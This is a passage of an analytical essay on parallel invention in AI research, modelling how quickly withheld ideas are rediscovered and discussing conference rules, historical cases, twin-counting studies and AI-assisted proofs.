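| Confidence as a reward | 21 May 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 7 |

The dates are for first arXiv versions, except for Anthropic's sparse autoencoder work, which is dated from its publication on Anthropic's website. Where there are three papers, the gap runs from the earliest to the latest. The median gap is 15 days and the longest is about nine weeks. The two quantum cryptography teams were even closer together in time, but their result was not an AI method.

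These cases are all well known, most of them because the papers came out together. They are not a random sample of parallel inventions in AI, so their median gap is weak evidence of the typical one.

### What conferences count as concurrent

A conference rule also keeps such gaps short. Reviewers can reject a paper that lacks a comparison with earlier work, so conferences have to decide how recent that work must be before authors can reasonably ignore it.

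- ICLR told reviewers for its 2025 conference that authors need not compare their work with papers published in the four months before the deadline. It also excused them for not knowing about work that existed only as a preprint.
- NeurIPS used two months for several years. For 2025 it set the cut-off at 1 March, two and a half months before the deadline.
- The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has used three months.
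- The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) has taken a different approach, telling reviewers not to reject a paper solely because it fails to cite or outperform a preprint.

Suppose group A publishes a method in January, and group B, unaware of A's work, finishes the same method in time for a September deadline. B's paper is an independent invention, but under a four-month rule it is late, and a reviewer will probably ask what it adds to A's. B can recast the paper as an improvement on A's method, publish it somewhere less demanding or drop it. It has little reason to publish the method as a parallel invention eight months after A's paper.

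If B had finished by an April deadline, it could have called A's paper concurrent work and kept its own claim to the idea. A researcher who collects parallel inventions by searching for the phrase "concurrent work" would find the pair if B finished in April, but not if it finished in September. The average gap in that collection would be short even if groups often reached the same idea eight months apart.

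The limit is not strict. The rules count back from the submission deadline, but a group that waits for acceptance may not post its paper on arXiv until several months later. Authors can also acknowledge an older independent paper, though few have much to gain from doing so.

### Gaps of years and decades

Some AI ideas have been discovered several times, years apart. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described an efficient way to calculate how the output of a long chain of operations depends on each input. This is the mathematics of backpropagation, although his thesis was about rounding errors and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published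 the paper that made the method famous.

The gap for backpropagation is therefore either 16 years or about one year, depending on where one starts. A list of parallel inventions that started with the mid-1980s papers on training neural networks would show another short gap. Interest in neural networks had revived by then, and several people were looking for a way to train networks with more than one layer.

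Linear attention took longer. Attention is the operation by which a language model draws on earlier words, and in its standard form the cost grows with the square of the text's length. In June 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues described a cheaper version. In a simplified form, each earlier word i has a key k_i and a value v_i, and the current word has a query q. The output adds up the values, weighting each one by how well its key matches the query:

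Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q.

The two sides are equal, but the right-hand side takes less computation for long texts, because the model can keep one running matrix in place of all the earlier words. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described "fast weights", a network that updates a matrix in this way, by adding the product of two vectors it has generated, and then uses that matrix to process the next input. Schmidhuber and others, led by Imanol Schlag, pointed out the equivalence in a 2021 paper. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in who was first, but the algebra is easy to check. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist in 1991. It dates from 2017 and gave people a reason to want attention that needed less computation.

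The gap for diffusion models was about four years. In March 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea of adding noise to data in small steps and training a network to reverse each step. In July 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method from a different starting idea, training a network to estimate which small changes would make a noisy image more probable. Jonathan Ho and colleagues connected the two methods in June 2020 and produced images good enough to attract many other researchers.

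We cannot infer a typical gap from these cases or the table. The 2015 diffusion paper was public throughout, so later researchers could have picked up part of the idea from it, directly or through colleagues. Historians can also nearly always find a precursor if they loosen the standard for what counts as the same idea. Linnainmaa's thesis, for example, contained the method but not the application that someone might have withheld in 1985.

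### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. The idea is usually dated to 28 January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google posted their paper on it, but people outside the research world had by then been doing it for about 18 months.

OpenAI began giving outsiders access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, and a version of it soon powered AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. By July, players and other early users were reporting on forums and social media, with screenshots but no measurements, that the model was bad at arithmetic when asked for the answer directly but did better when a character in the story worked through the problem in steps. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell recommended similar techniques in a paper on writing prompts, such as an opening line that tells the model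 to split the problem into steps.

On 30 November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues posted a paper on "scratchpads", in which they trained models to write down intermediate steps for tasks such as long addition and predicting the output of a computer program. Wei's group posted its paper 59 days later. Its method needed only a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training. The group tested the method systematically and found that it helped large models much more than small ones. In a later version of the paper, eight worked examples raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school maths problems from 18 to 57 percent.

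A list of parallel inventions compiled from AI papers might include scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, with a gap of two months. By then the core idea had been public for more than a year, in places few researchers would have thought to cite. Those researchers may still have heard about it, so it is unclear how many independent discoveries there were.

The case also shows that a good idea can take a while to reach the literature. Trying this one took a single prompt and no special equipment. Many people had access to GPT-3, and some of them knew that the trick worked. Yet nobody published a thorough test for a year and a half, perhaps because those who knew about the trick were playing a game and had no reason to write a paper.

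### Huang's count of ICLR twins

Huang appears to have made the only attempt to count parallel inventions across a whole AI conference, using 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

Huang adapted the method that Kim and colleagues used for physics. It gives each paper a set of coordinates summarising the research that followed from it. Two papers from the same year became a candidate pair if their coordinates were nearly identical. Several filters then reduced the number of pairs.

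| Filter | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and nearly identical coordinates | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| Each cited by at least three other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both assigned to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are "an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics". The study does not support this.

The citation filter removes nearly all the pairs. Huang had good reason to apply it, because a paper's coordinates mean little when few papers cite it. Before filtering, the two most similar pairs joined papers on unrelated subjects, and one of them matched a paper on networks with one on regression. But the filter may also remove genuine twins. It counts only citations from other ICLR submissions, so a paper with hundreds of citations from other conferences could fail. Most of the known twins were never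 in this set of papers, including two from the table of AI twins, speculative decoding and variational autoencoders.

Huang then checked whether later papers often cited both papers in each remaining pair, and whether neither paper cited the other. Of the 162 pairs, 115 passed. Only four of the 162 were on the same topic, so at least 111 of the pairs that passed joined papers on different topics, which can hardly be the same discovery. Huang names one same-topic pair that passed, from robotics in 2023. One paper is about learning the lengths that matter when a robot fits objects into spaces, and the other is a benchmark for the safety of robot hands. Judging by their titles, they are not the same idea either.

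The rule against citing each other works particularly badly in AI, where authors commonly cite concurrent work and reviewers expect it. Jang et al. (2017), which presented the Gumbel-softmax at ICLR, and its twin paper both fall within the years Huang studied. The pair would fail the check because Jang's paper acknowledges the other, even though that acknowledgement is the best evidence that the discoveries were independent.

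Kim and colleagues did the reverse in physics, accepting papers as independent discoveries in their hand check because the authors acknowledged their counterparts. In one of these papers, the authors say they had recently become aware of similar work by another group. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* also describes two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, that announced the same new particle on 11 November 1974, published in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Huang's check would also reject that pair.

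Dropping the rule would not change Huang's total much, because it removed only seven of the 80 most similar pairs that survived the filters. Another 12 failed because too few later papers cited both members of the pair. But any acknowledged twins that survived the filters would be among the seven the rule removed.

Another problem with the comparison with physics is that Huang's case for rarity rests on the 0.2 percent of the raw pool that passed the check, and Kim and colleagues reported no such figure for physics. Their pool was also much smaller, because they paired each paper only with its closest match, whereas Huang kept every pair above a threshold. Among Huang's top 80 pairs, 76 percent passed, against 80 percent of the papers that Kim and colleagues examined by hand. Those two figures measure different things, but there is no sign of a tenfold difference in them.

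Huang suggests three reasons why twins might be rarer in AI, and the most plausible is that preprints circulate quickly. A group that reads a rival's preprint while working on the same idea will cite it, and the parallel discovery then looks like one paper following another. That would make recorded twins scarce even if many groups were close to the same idea. A fairer count would keep pairs that cite each other, take into account how each paper describes the other, and include citations from the whole field.

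## What do short gaps say about the wait for a withheld idea?

Most independent searches for an idea end when it is published, so known parallel discoveries are close together in time, however long the second would otherwise have taken. A simple model shows how little we can learn from these gaps about the wait for a withheld idea, and what evidence would be more informative.

### A model of gaps and waits

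Suppose group A has an idea and publishes it after a disclosure window of length T. Other groups find the idea at random moments, at an average rate of r per year. If r = 2, another group finds it after six months on average. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that r is constant and the same for every idea, and that every group takes equally long to turn an idea into a paper. The gap between two papers then equals the gap between the two discoveries.

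The chance that no other group has found the idea by time t is e^(−rt). This gives us:

- the share of ideas with a twin: 1 − e^(−rT)
- the mean gap among twins: 1/r − T/(e^(rT) − 1)
- the mean wait if A never publishes: 1/r

The mean gap is always below T/2. It would be exactly T/2 if the second group were equally likely to arrive at any moment in the window. But a group that arrives late in the window may be third, so the second arrival comes slightly before the midpoint on average.

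With a window of six months, the model gives these results:

| Rediscovery rate r (per year) | Ideas with a twin | Mean gap among twins | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 3.0 months | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 3.0 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 22% | 2.9 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 39% | 2.8 months | 1 year |
| 2 | 63% | 2.5 months | 6 months |

From the top row to the bottom one, the wait falls fortyfold, but the mean gap falls by only two weeks. That difference is useless unless we know the window precisely. If the window were five months instead of six, the slow ideas in the top row would have the same mean gap as the fast ideas in the bottom row, 2.5 months. The share of ideas with a twin is much more informative, because it rises from 2.5 percent to 63 percent.

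The AI twins listed earlier had a median gap of 15 days. In this model, a one-month window would produce a gap of about 15 days at any of the rates in the table, so the 15-day median could simply reflect how quickly AI researchers post their work.

Longer windows allow longer gaps. Charles Darwin wrote an essay on natural selection in 1844 but did not publish it. Alfred Wallace reached the same idea in 1858, and the Linnean Society heard papers by both men at one meeting that summer. The gap between their publication dates is therefore zero, even though Wallace had the idea at least 14 years after Darwin.

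### From the share of twins to the wait

If we know the share of ideas with twins, s, and the length of the window, we can work backwards to the rate:

r = −ln(1 − s) / T.

New Things Under the Sun made a rough calculation of this kind from the studies in which 2 to 3 percent of projects had a rival who finished in time, assuming that a project takes a year from conception to publication. If someone drops an idea, the chance that another person will publish it is then 2 to 3 percent each year. The chance that nobody publishes it for 20 years is 67 percent at the lower rate (0.98^20) and 54 percent at the higher one (0.97^20). At 10 percent a year, it would be 12 percent. The 10 percent illustrates what the rate might be for an important idea, but nobody has measured it.

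These results depend heavily on the assumed window. If a project takes two years and the risk over the whole project is still 2 to 3 percent, the chance that no one finds the idea for 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

For protein structures, though, the window is shorter than a year. The Protein Data Bank usually releases a structure two to six months after a team deposits it, according to Hill and Stein (2025) in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They define a race as two or more teams depositing the same structure before any of them could see another's. Among 67,297 projects, they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects. If we count each race as one discovery and every other project as a separate discovery, more than one team made about 2.5 percent of the discoveries.

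With a six-month window, that share implies a mean wait of 20 years and a 37 percent chance that a structure goes unfound for 20 years. With a two-month window, the mean wait falls to just under seven years and the chance to 5 percent. Both chances are well below the 54 to 67 percent obtained by treating a similar figure as a yearly risk. Some of the projects outside races may have been follow-ups to known structures, in which case the true share of twins would be higher and the waits shorter.

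Even in the field with the best records, the estimated wait ranges from seven to 20 years, depending on the window. That is much longer than the gaps structural biologists see, which are rarely more than a few months.

### Rivals who leave no trace

The share of twins can be misleading too, because groups that lose a race may drop the project without telling anyone. Hill and Stein give this as one of three reasons races are hard to study. When it happens, the estimate of r is too low and the estimated wait is too long.

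Suppose that only a fraction f of the groups that find an idea within the window leave a record of it. The share of ideas with a visible twin is then 1 − e^(−frT), and estimating the rate from that share gives fr instead of r. If three out of four groups leave no record, a true wait of six months will look like two years.

That is a large error, but it cannot explain every long wait. If the true wait were six months, about 39 of every 40 rivals would have to leave no record for only 2.5 percent of ideas to have visible twins within a six-month window. Finished work in structural biology disappears far less often than that. The Protein Data Bank includes even projects that never became papers, and 85 percent of the scooped projects were published.

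Unfinished work is harder to trace. Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams scooped after depositing. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's result. Their papers no longer report quite the same thing as the winner's, so a search for twins might well miss them.

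These teams need not bias the estimate for proteins. If we date a discovery from its deposit, they would have arrived after the window closed, and the model already allows for late arrivals. But an AI group has nowhere to deposit finished work. It might have a method running for months, then abandon its draft when a rival's preprint appears. Counts of AI twins therefore probably miss a larger share of rivals than counts of protein structures do, though nobody knows how much larger.

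Merton's view that all discoveries are in principle multiples relies on such missing rivals. The historian Brooke, summarizing him in the *London Review of Books*, writes that Merton took singletons to be "merely forestalled multiples". Part of Merton's evidence was how much scientists care about priority, since they would have less reason to hurry if nobody else were close. He noted that scientists hide their early work for fear of losing the race, and cited a survey in which leading American scientists named rivalry as their most common motive after curiosity.

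Scientists seem to overestimate the risk of being scooped, however. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27 percent, but the true figure was about 3 percent. The question covered only the last few months of a project, so rivals who gave up earlier cannot explain the difference. An AI researcher's feeling that someone else is about to publish her idea may be just as unreliable.

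Merton's argument also doesn't establish how long the wait is. Suppose every idea has a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year. Someone would eventually find each idea again, so every singleton would be a forestalled multiple, as Merton argued. But with a six-month window, 97.5 percent of ideas would still look like singletons, and a withheld idea would take an average of 20 years to be rediscovered.

### Easy and hard ideas

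The model so far gives every idea the same r, but the long-tailed counts from Li and colleagues make that unlikely. The protein races also suggest that r varies. If each of the 1,611 races had involved exactly two projects, there would have been 3,222 projects, but there were 3,279, which is 57 more. If all structures had the same rate, we would expect only about 20 more.

Suppose there are 100 easy ideas with r = 2 and 100 hard ones with r = 0.05. With a six-month window, 63 of the easy ideas will have twins, but only two or three of the hard ones will. Easy ideas then make up 96 percent of the twins, so we would learn almost nothing about the hard ideas even if we studied the twins carefully.

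Now suppose all 200 discoverers keep their ideas private. The median wait for another group to find an idea is about 16 months, but the mean is more than ten years because the hard ideas take 20 years on average. A researcher who ignored the mixture of easy and hard ideas and used the overall share of twins, 33 percent, would calculate a mean wait of 15 months, about an eighth of the true figure.

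Judging by the median, a safety researcher who has one of these ideas and cannot tell which kind it is should expect that someone else will, more likely than not, have it within a year and a half. To find the total delay from all 200 decisions, we need the mean, and nearly all of that delay comes from the hard ideas.

The researcher also learns something as time passes. At first, the odds that her idea is hard are even. If a year goes by and nobody else has found it, the odds that it is hard rise to 88 percent, and the expected further wait grows from about ten years to almost 18. (This assumes that she would know if someone else found it. A rival who also kept quiet would look just like no rival at all.)

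She can apply the same reasoning to the time before her own discovery. If the necessary tools had been available for ten years and plenty of people would have wanted the result, someone would almost certainly have found an easy idea by then. She has much less reason to think her idea is hard if the tools arrived last month.

Others might also find a hard idea in pieces. Merton thought that if a scientific genius's discoveries had stayed unknown, a group of other scientists would eventually have made them, but no single scientist would have made them all. Suppose an idea has three separate parts, and other people would find each part after a year on average. Finding all three would take an average of one year and ten months, even if somebody combined them immediately.

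The window may also vary with r. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who weigh the benefit of more time on a project against the risk that a rival publishes first, and who rush the most competitive projects as a result. Crowded fields may therefore have shorter windows, which leave less time for twins. At r = 2, shortening the window from six months to one would cut the share of ideas with twins from 63 percent to 15 percent. This is another reason not to take Huang's low count of twins at an AI conference as a sign of long waits.

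### When the rate changes

The rediscovery rate of a single idea can also change over time. New Things Under the Sun notes that it could rise if new knowledge brings a missed discovery within reach, or fall if the field moves on.

Whitty describes several cases in mathematics where an "unlocking idea" seems to have set off a burst of discoveries. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım ended a stalemate of almost 20 years on the gaps between prime numbers. Their work opened the way for independent advances by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard in 2013. Three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops appeared around 2003. All three relied on a 70-page result that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987.

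Another of Whitty's cases is a conjecture that Bartel van der Waerden made in 1926 and that two mathematicians independently proved around 1980. If the rate had been constant, and low enough to leave a problem open for 54 years, the chance of a second proof within a year of the first would have been about 2 percent. Whitty picked the case because of the coincidence, so that number is only weak evidence against a constant rate. Still, the rate had more likely risen by 1980, perhaps because of a partial result 20 years earlier.

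A hard idea may not stay undiscovered for long, because a new tool can make it easier to find. Suppose that r, the yearly rate of rediscovery, is 0.05 when a researcher withholds her idea, but a new tool raises it to 2 after three years. The mean wait is then just over three years, instead of the 20 years expected at the original rate. A study of the first two years would have found the low rate but no sign that it would rise.

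But a prerequisite does not always lead to discoveries straight away. The three proofs about Moufang loops came 16 years after Kleidman's theorem, and both proofs of van der Waerden's conjecture used an inequality from the 1930s. The tool that made a discovery possible is easy to identify once the discovery has been made. In AI, someone who predicted a jump in the rate of discovery every time a new tool appeared would probably be wrong many times.

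Demand for an idea can matter as much as the tools needed to find it. In 1979, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. A French textbook from 1870 already contained most of it. Whitty quotes a plausible explanation that the theorem was neglected because it had little use until mathematicians could combine it with a classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups.

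Some new tools may keep the rate low because few people can use them. In 1977, separate authors made the same conjecture about colouring graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Whitty finds this unsurprising, since many people were working on such problems. The proof came in 1998, in a long, computer-assisted doctoral thesis that used methods only a small, closely connected group had mastered. Whitty thinks there was very little chance of anyone else proving it in the same year.

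### What would measure the rate in AI?

If we had dated records of private AI ideas and of when other groups reached them, we could estimate r directly. If the rate is constant, the best estimate is the number of ideas that others found divided by the total time the ideas went unfound during the observation period. The sample must include ideas that nobody found, because their time counts toward the total. Leaving them out would bring back the original problem with gaps.

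The study does not need to be large. Suppose an AI company recorded 20 private ideas and followed each for two years. We would expect other groups to find about two of them if r = 0.05, and nearly all 20 if r = 2. A larger sample could also show whether some ideas were easy to find and others hard, because the number still unfound would then drop quickly at first and level off later.

With windows this long, the gaps would also be informative. If discoverers kept quiet for ten years, the mean gap among twins would be 4.6 years at r = 0.05 and six months at r = 2. Security researchers have studied rediscovery this way for some secret software flaws.

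The main difficulty is that one company's records can't show whether a rival had the same idea and also kept it private. We would need dated experiment logs from several companies, including logs for projects they dropped after reading someone else's paper. We would also need to know who had changed jobs or heard rumours, since a method that a new employee brought to the second company was not discovered independently.

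Records of failed attempts would be valuable too. Merton complained that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. If ten groups were trying and only one succeeded, r may stay low even though the problem is popular. If only one group was trying, r could rise quickly once others took an interest. We can rarely learn which was the case from published papers, but we might from the logs.

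Companies could start collecting such data without revealing their ideas. A researcher can write down an idea, run the file through a cryptographic hash function and publish the short code it produces. Years later, she can release the file to prove that she had written it by the date she published the code. The sample would not represent all AI ideas, because companies are probably more careful to hide ideas that look valuable. More rivals are also likely to be looking for those ideas, so the measured rate of rediscovery would be too high for a strange idea that nobody else thinks is worth trying.

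## Why do several groups reach the same AI idea at once?

If N groups can find an idea, and each finds it at an average rate of p per year, the rediscovery rate is r = Np. Parallel inventions cluster when something suddenly increases N, or raises p for many groups at once. In AI, several things do this, and each affects different ideas.

### A missing piece arrives

The two "tree of thought" papers of May 2023 both needed a capable language model. Jieyi Long used the model behind ChatGPT, and Shunyu Yao's group used GPT-4. OpenAI had opened both models to developers only that March.

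When a prerequisite for an idea appears, every group can start on the same day, so several are likely to finish at about the same time. The rediscovery rate jumps for ideas that depend on the new prerequisite and doesn't change for others. The age of an idea's newest prerequisite therefore predicts competition from other groups better than the average time between independent discoveries of the same idea.

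### Hardware becomes cheap enough

Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, date from the 1980s. In 2011 and 2012, groups in Switzerland and Toronto each won image-recognition contests with large ones trained on graphics cards made for video games. The two efforts were not fully independent, since the Toronto paper cites the Swiss work, but both became possible only when a cheap chip could do the arithmetic.

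Many later ideas needed little hardware. The experiments in the original Transformer paper ran on one machine with eight graphics chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how much computation was needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half could have been developed with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half with no more hardware than eight modern Nvidia H100 chips. A university lab can afford that, so N is large for such ideas.

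The requirements are rising, however. Leaving out innovations that needed almost no computation, the amount used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If this continues, fewer groups will be able to find a typical new idea. (The figures count only published experiments, so they omit whatever the researchers spent on failures.)

### Ideas that work only at scale

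Some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ideas account for most of the measured progress in language-model algorithms.

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When researchers removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time, most made less than a twofold difference. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

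The Transformer turned out to be different. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Suppose that the LSTM's error falls with compute C as aC^(−α) and the Transformer's as bC^(−β), leaving aside the error that no model can remove. The Transformer can then match an LSTM trained with compute C while using only C/f(C), where

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

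If α and β are equal, f is a constant and the Transformer is better by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that β is larger, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and got a factor of 352.

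In 2022 developers learned a better way to divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text, and this second change also mattered more at scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That share is calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

If someone had conceived the Transformer when computers were much weaker, it might have shown no advantage over the LSTM. The study's growth rates imply that this advantage, about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. With a millionth of the 2017 compute, the same trend would make the Transformer slightly worse than the LSTM. Nobody has tested the trend at that scale, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt small models and help large ones.

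An inventor in that position might run a fair test, see no benefit and drop the idea. Others could do the same for years. Once the hardware arrives, every group with enough of it can see the benefit, and several may publish within months. Computing power has been growing fairly predictably, so a long period without a rival is poor evidence that an idea of this kind will stay undiscovered.

The finding is disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted curves to the results of published models and found that changes in the exponents had contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents directly, which is more convincing, but their models had at most 29 million parameters. Their figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation, and on whether they tuned the LSTM as well as an LSTM enthusiast would have.

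*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales but offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If so, they would have found other ideas if the supply of chips had been fixed. Either way, growth in computing power leads many groups to the same ideas at the same time.

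### Everyone knows about the problem

In their parallel papers on attention, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both addressed the amount of computation a model needs to read whole books, a problem for every company that wants its model to do so. Both reported results on the same popular test, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a very long text.

A shared benchmark or a known failure increases N, the number of people working on a problem, especially if the problem is important. But those people may try different solutions. The rate of rediscovery is high when the problem is well known and a competent person would try the solution early.

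### Researchers who think alike

AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same few conferences and often move between the same employers. The Google and DeepMind teams that worked on speculative decoding even had the same parent company.

Suppose ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of thinking of a given idea this year. If the chances are independent and one group has the idea, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine has it too. Now suppose a shared education makes half of all ideas easier to think of, so that each group has a 20 percent chance of finding each one, but puts the other half out of reach. Each group still finds 10 percent of all ideas on average, but when one group has an idea, the chance that at least one other group has it rises to 87 percent.

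A shared background raises the rediscovery rate for ideas that fit it and lowers the rate for the rest. A researcher who reached her idea through the usual papers and methods should expect others to find it too. She has less reason to expect this if the idea depended on something she learned in another field.

Conference deadlines also make papers appear together, but they affect when groups publish more than when they have ideas.

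### A public result shows that it can be done

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both released reports on training reasoning models. Both companies had found that they could train a model by rewarding correct final answers, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders suspected were behind OpenAI's o1. If neither company learned the method from the other, this is a case of parallel invention with zero days between the two publications.

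Both followed o1, though, which OpenAI had shown publicly four months earlier. A demonstration like that raises N, because more groups try the idea, and raises p, because they don't give up after the first failures. The rate was therefore probably lower before OpenAI showed o1.

### Ideas out of fashion

Fashion may partly explain the four-year gap between the first two diffusion methods. Much of the field was then working on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to create images that another can't distinguish from real ones.

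If two groups are in a position to find an idea and p is 0.05 per year for each, the mean wait is ten years. If the subject becomes fashionable and 40 groups take it up, the mean wait falls to six months, even though the idea is no easier to find. While the subject is unfashionable, the rate of discovery is low because few people are looking for the idea and some who think of it don't pursue it.

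### Two proofs from one model

The two teams that solved the same quantum cryptography problem in July 2026 submitted their proofs three hours and 18 minutes apart.

Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop a thief from turning one encrypted message into two readable ones. A sender encrypts a single bit, 0 or 1, as a quantum state. A thief without the key splits that state between two accomplices who cannot communicate. Both then learn the key, and they win if both name the right bit. They can always win half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance. Researchers wanted an efficient scheme that kept the accomplices' chance of winning barely above half without relying on unproven assumptions.

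Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord set out the modern version of the problem in 2019. By spring 2026, one scheme offered only a weak guarantee, and another offered a strong one but took impractically long to run.

In the solution, the key assigns each of n quantum bits one of four labels, I, X, Y or Z. The last three each specify a measurement that gives +1 or −1, and I means no measurement. Alice prepares the quantum bits at random, except that the results must multiply to +1 if her message is 0 and −1 if it is 1. The accomplices' chance of winning is then at most

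1/2 + (1/2)√(2^n / (4^n − 1)).

With 20 quantum bits, that is about 50.05 percent.

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, he and Amit Sahai of UCLA both heard it posed in a talk that July at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Each then gave the problem to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system that runs four AI agents in parallel by default.

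In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) says he had the agents work for two hours at a time and checked their progress. In the early rounds, they proved only weaker limits on the accomplices' chances. He pushed them towards a simpler kind of proof, and they found a complete one in the sixth round.

Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of UC Santa Barbara, used a UCLA system that gets AI models to propose solutions and criticise them. Some of the ideas for their setup came from a prompt that OpenAI published on 9 July, after using it on a conjecture about graphs. Ananth and Sahai submitted first, and neither paper was public when Ragavan submitted his. One of Ananth's students, a friend of Ragavan's, noticed the overlap that day.

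### How independent were the two proofs?

The teams used the same model and got the question from the same talk. Ragavan calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical" apart from the proof of one step. The teams have since merged their work in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which states that people chose the research question and AI came up with the approach and developed the proof.

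The encryption scheme was not entirely new either, because Broadbent and several collaborators had published a closely related one that used a much smaller set of keys. Ananth told Scientific American that just before posting he remembered, "I've seen this scheme somewhere."

A third group reached part of the result without the talk. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) studies a family of schemes that includes Ragavan's. The group say they had the idea themselves in May 2026 and that AI models helped with some of the later research. They proved only partial security, so their work is a parallel invention of the scheme, not of the full proof.

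In this case we can see both the wait and the gap. If Ananth and Sahai had kept their proof private, someone else would have had it that afternoon. But journalists covered the case because it was such a coincidence, and we can't work out a rate because nobody has counted the people who gave the same problem to the same model and failed to solve it. Ragavan's experience suggests that the model helped, since he failed without it and succeeded within about two weeks with it, but other researchers had published useful results in the meantime.

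More overlapping work followed in August. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026) proved a result that leads to unclonable encryption by another route. Their paper, *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, lists two other new papers on related questions as concurrent. The July proofs may have drawn attention to the field.

### Are papers repeating each other more?

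If AI tools lead many researchers to the same ideas, the literature should become more repetitive. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, looked for repetition in more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning and quantum computing. For each field and year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the five years before. They kept both sample sizes fixed so that growth in the literature alone would not produce more matches.

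A program flagged pairs of passages that had similar meanings and several technical terms in common, but shared no author or five-word sequence. One language model then summarised each passage in at most 20 words, and another judged from the summaries alone whether the two passages made the same scientific point.

It found 139 same-idea pairs in 2025, 5.38 times the annual average for 2015 to 2020. The share of text that resembled recent work also tripled, from 0.43 to 1.34 percent.

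The steepest part of the increase coincides with the spread of AI-assisted writing, which Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a plausible contributor. But they do not claim that language models caused the increase. Its best-fitting start is 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and their data cannot separate AI from other causes, such as fields settling on a shared vocabulary.

The result is also weaker evidence about ideas than it appears. The program had to flag two passages as similar before the language model could judge whether they expressed the same idea. If scientists now write in a more uniform style, the program will catch repeated ideas that it would have missed in 2015. The passages may also contain only background or a minor point. Finally, the later authors could have read the earlier paper without citing it, so two papers that share an idea may not be a parallel invention.

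### Do language models repeat their own research ideas?

In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a single topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. The model is now old, but researchers have also found repetition in newer experiments.

In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a language model suggested one future project to each of 24 researchers. The suggestions contained 22 distinct ideas. Since 24 people form 276 possible pairs, two repeats amount to about one match per 140 pairs. At that rate, a researcher in a community of 1,000 similar people would share her suggestion with about seven of them, though the pilot is far too small for that number to be reliable.

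*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the related work behind human research ideas and compared the kinds of ideas they proposed with the human ones. The models mostly proposed combining or synthesising existing work. People's ideas covered a much wider range, and the difference held across model families and scientific fields.

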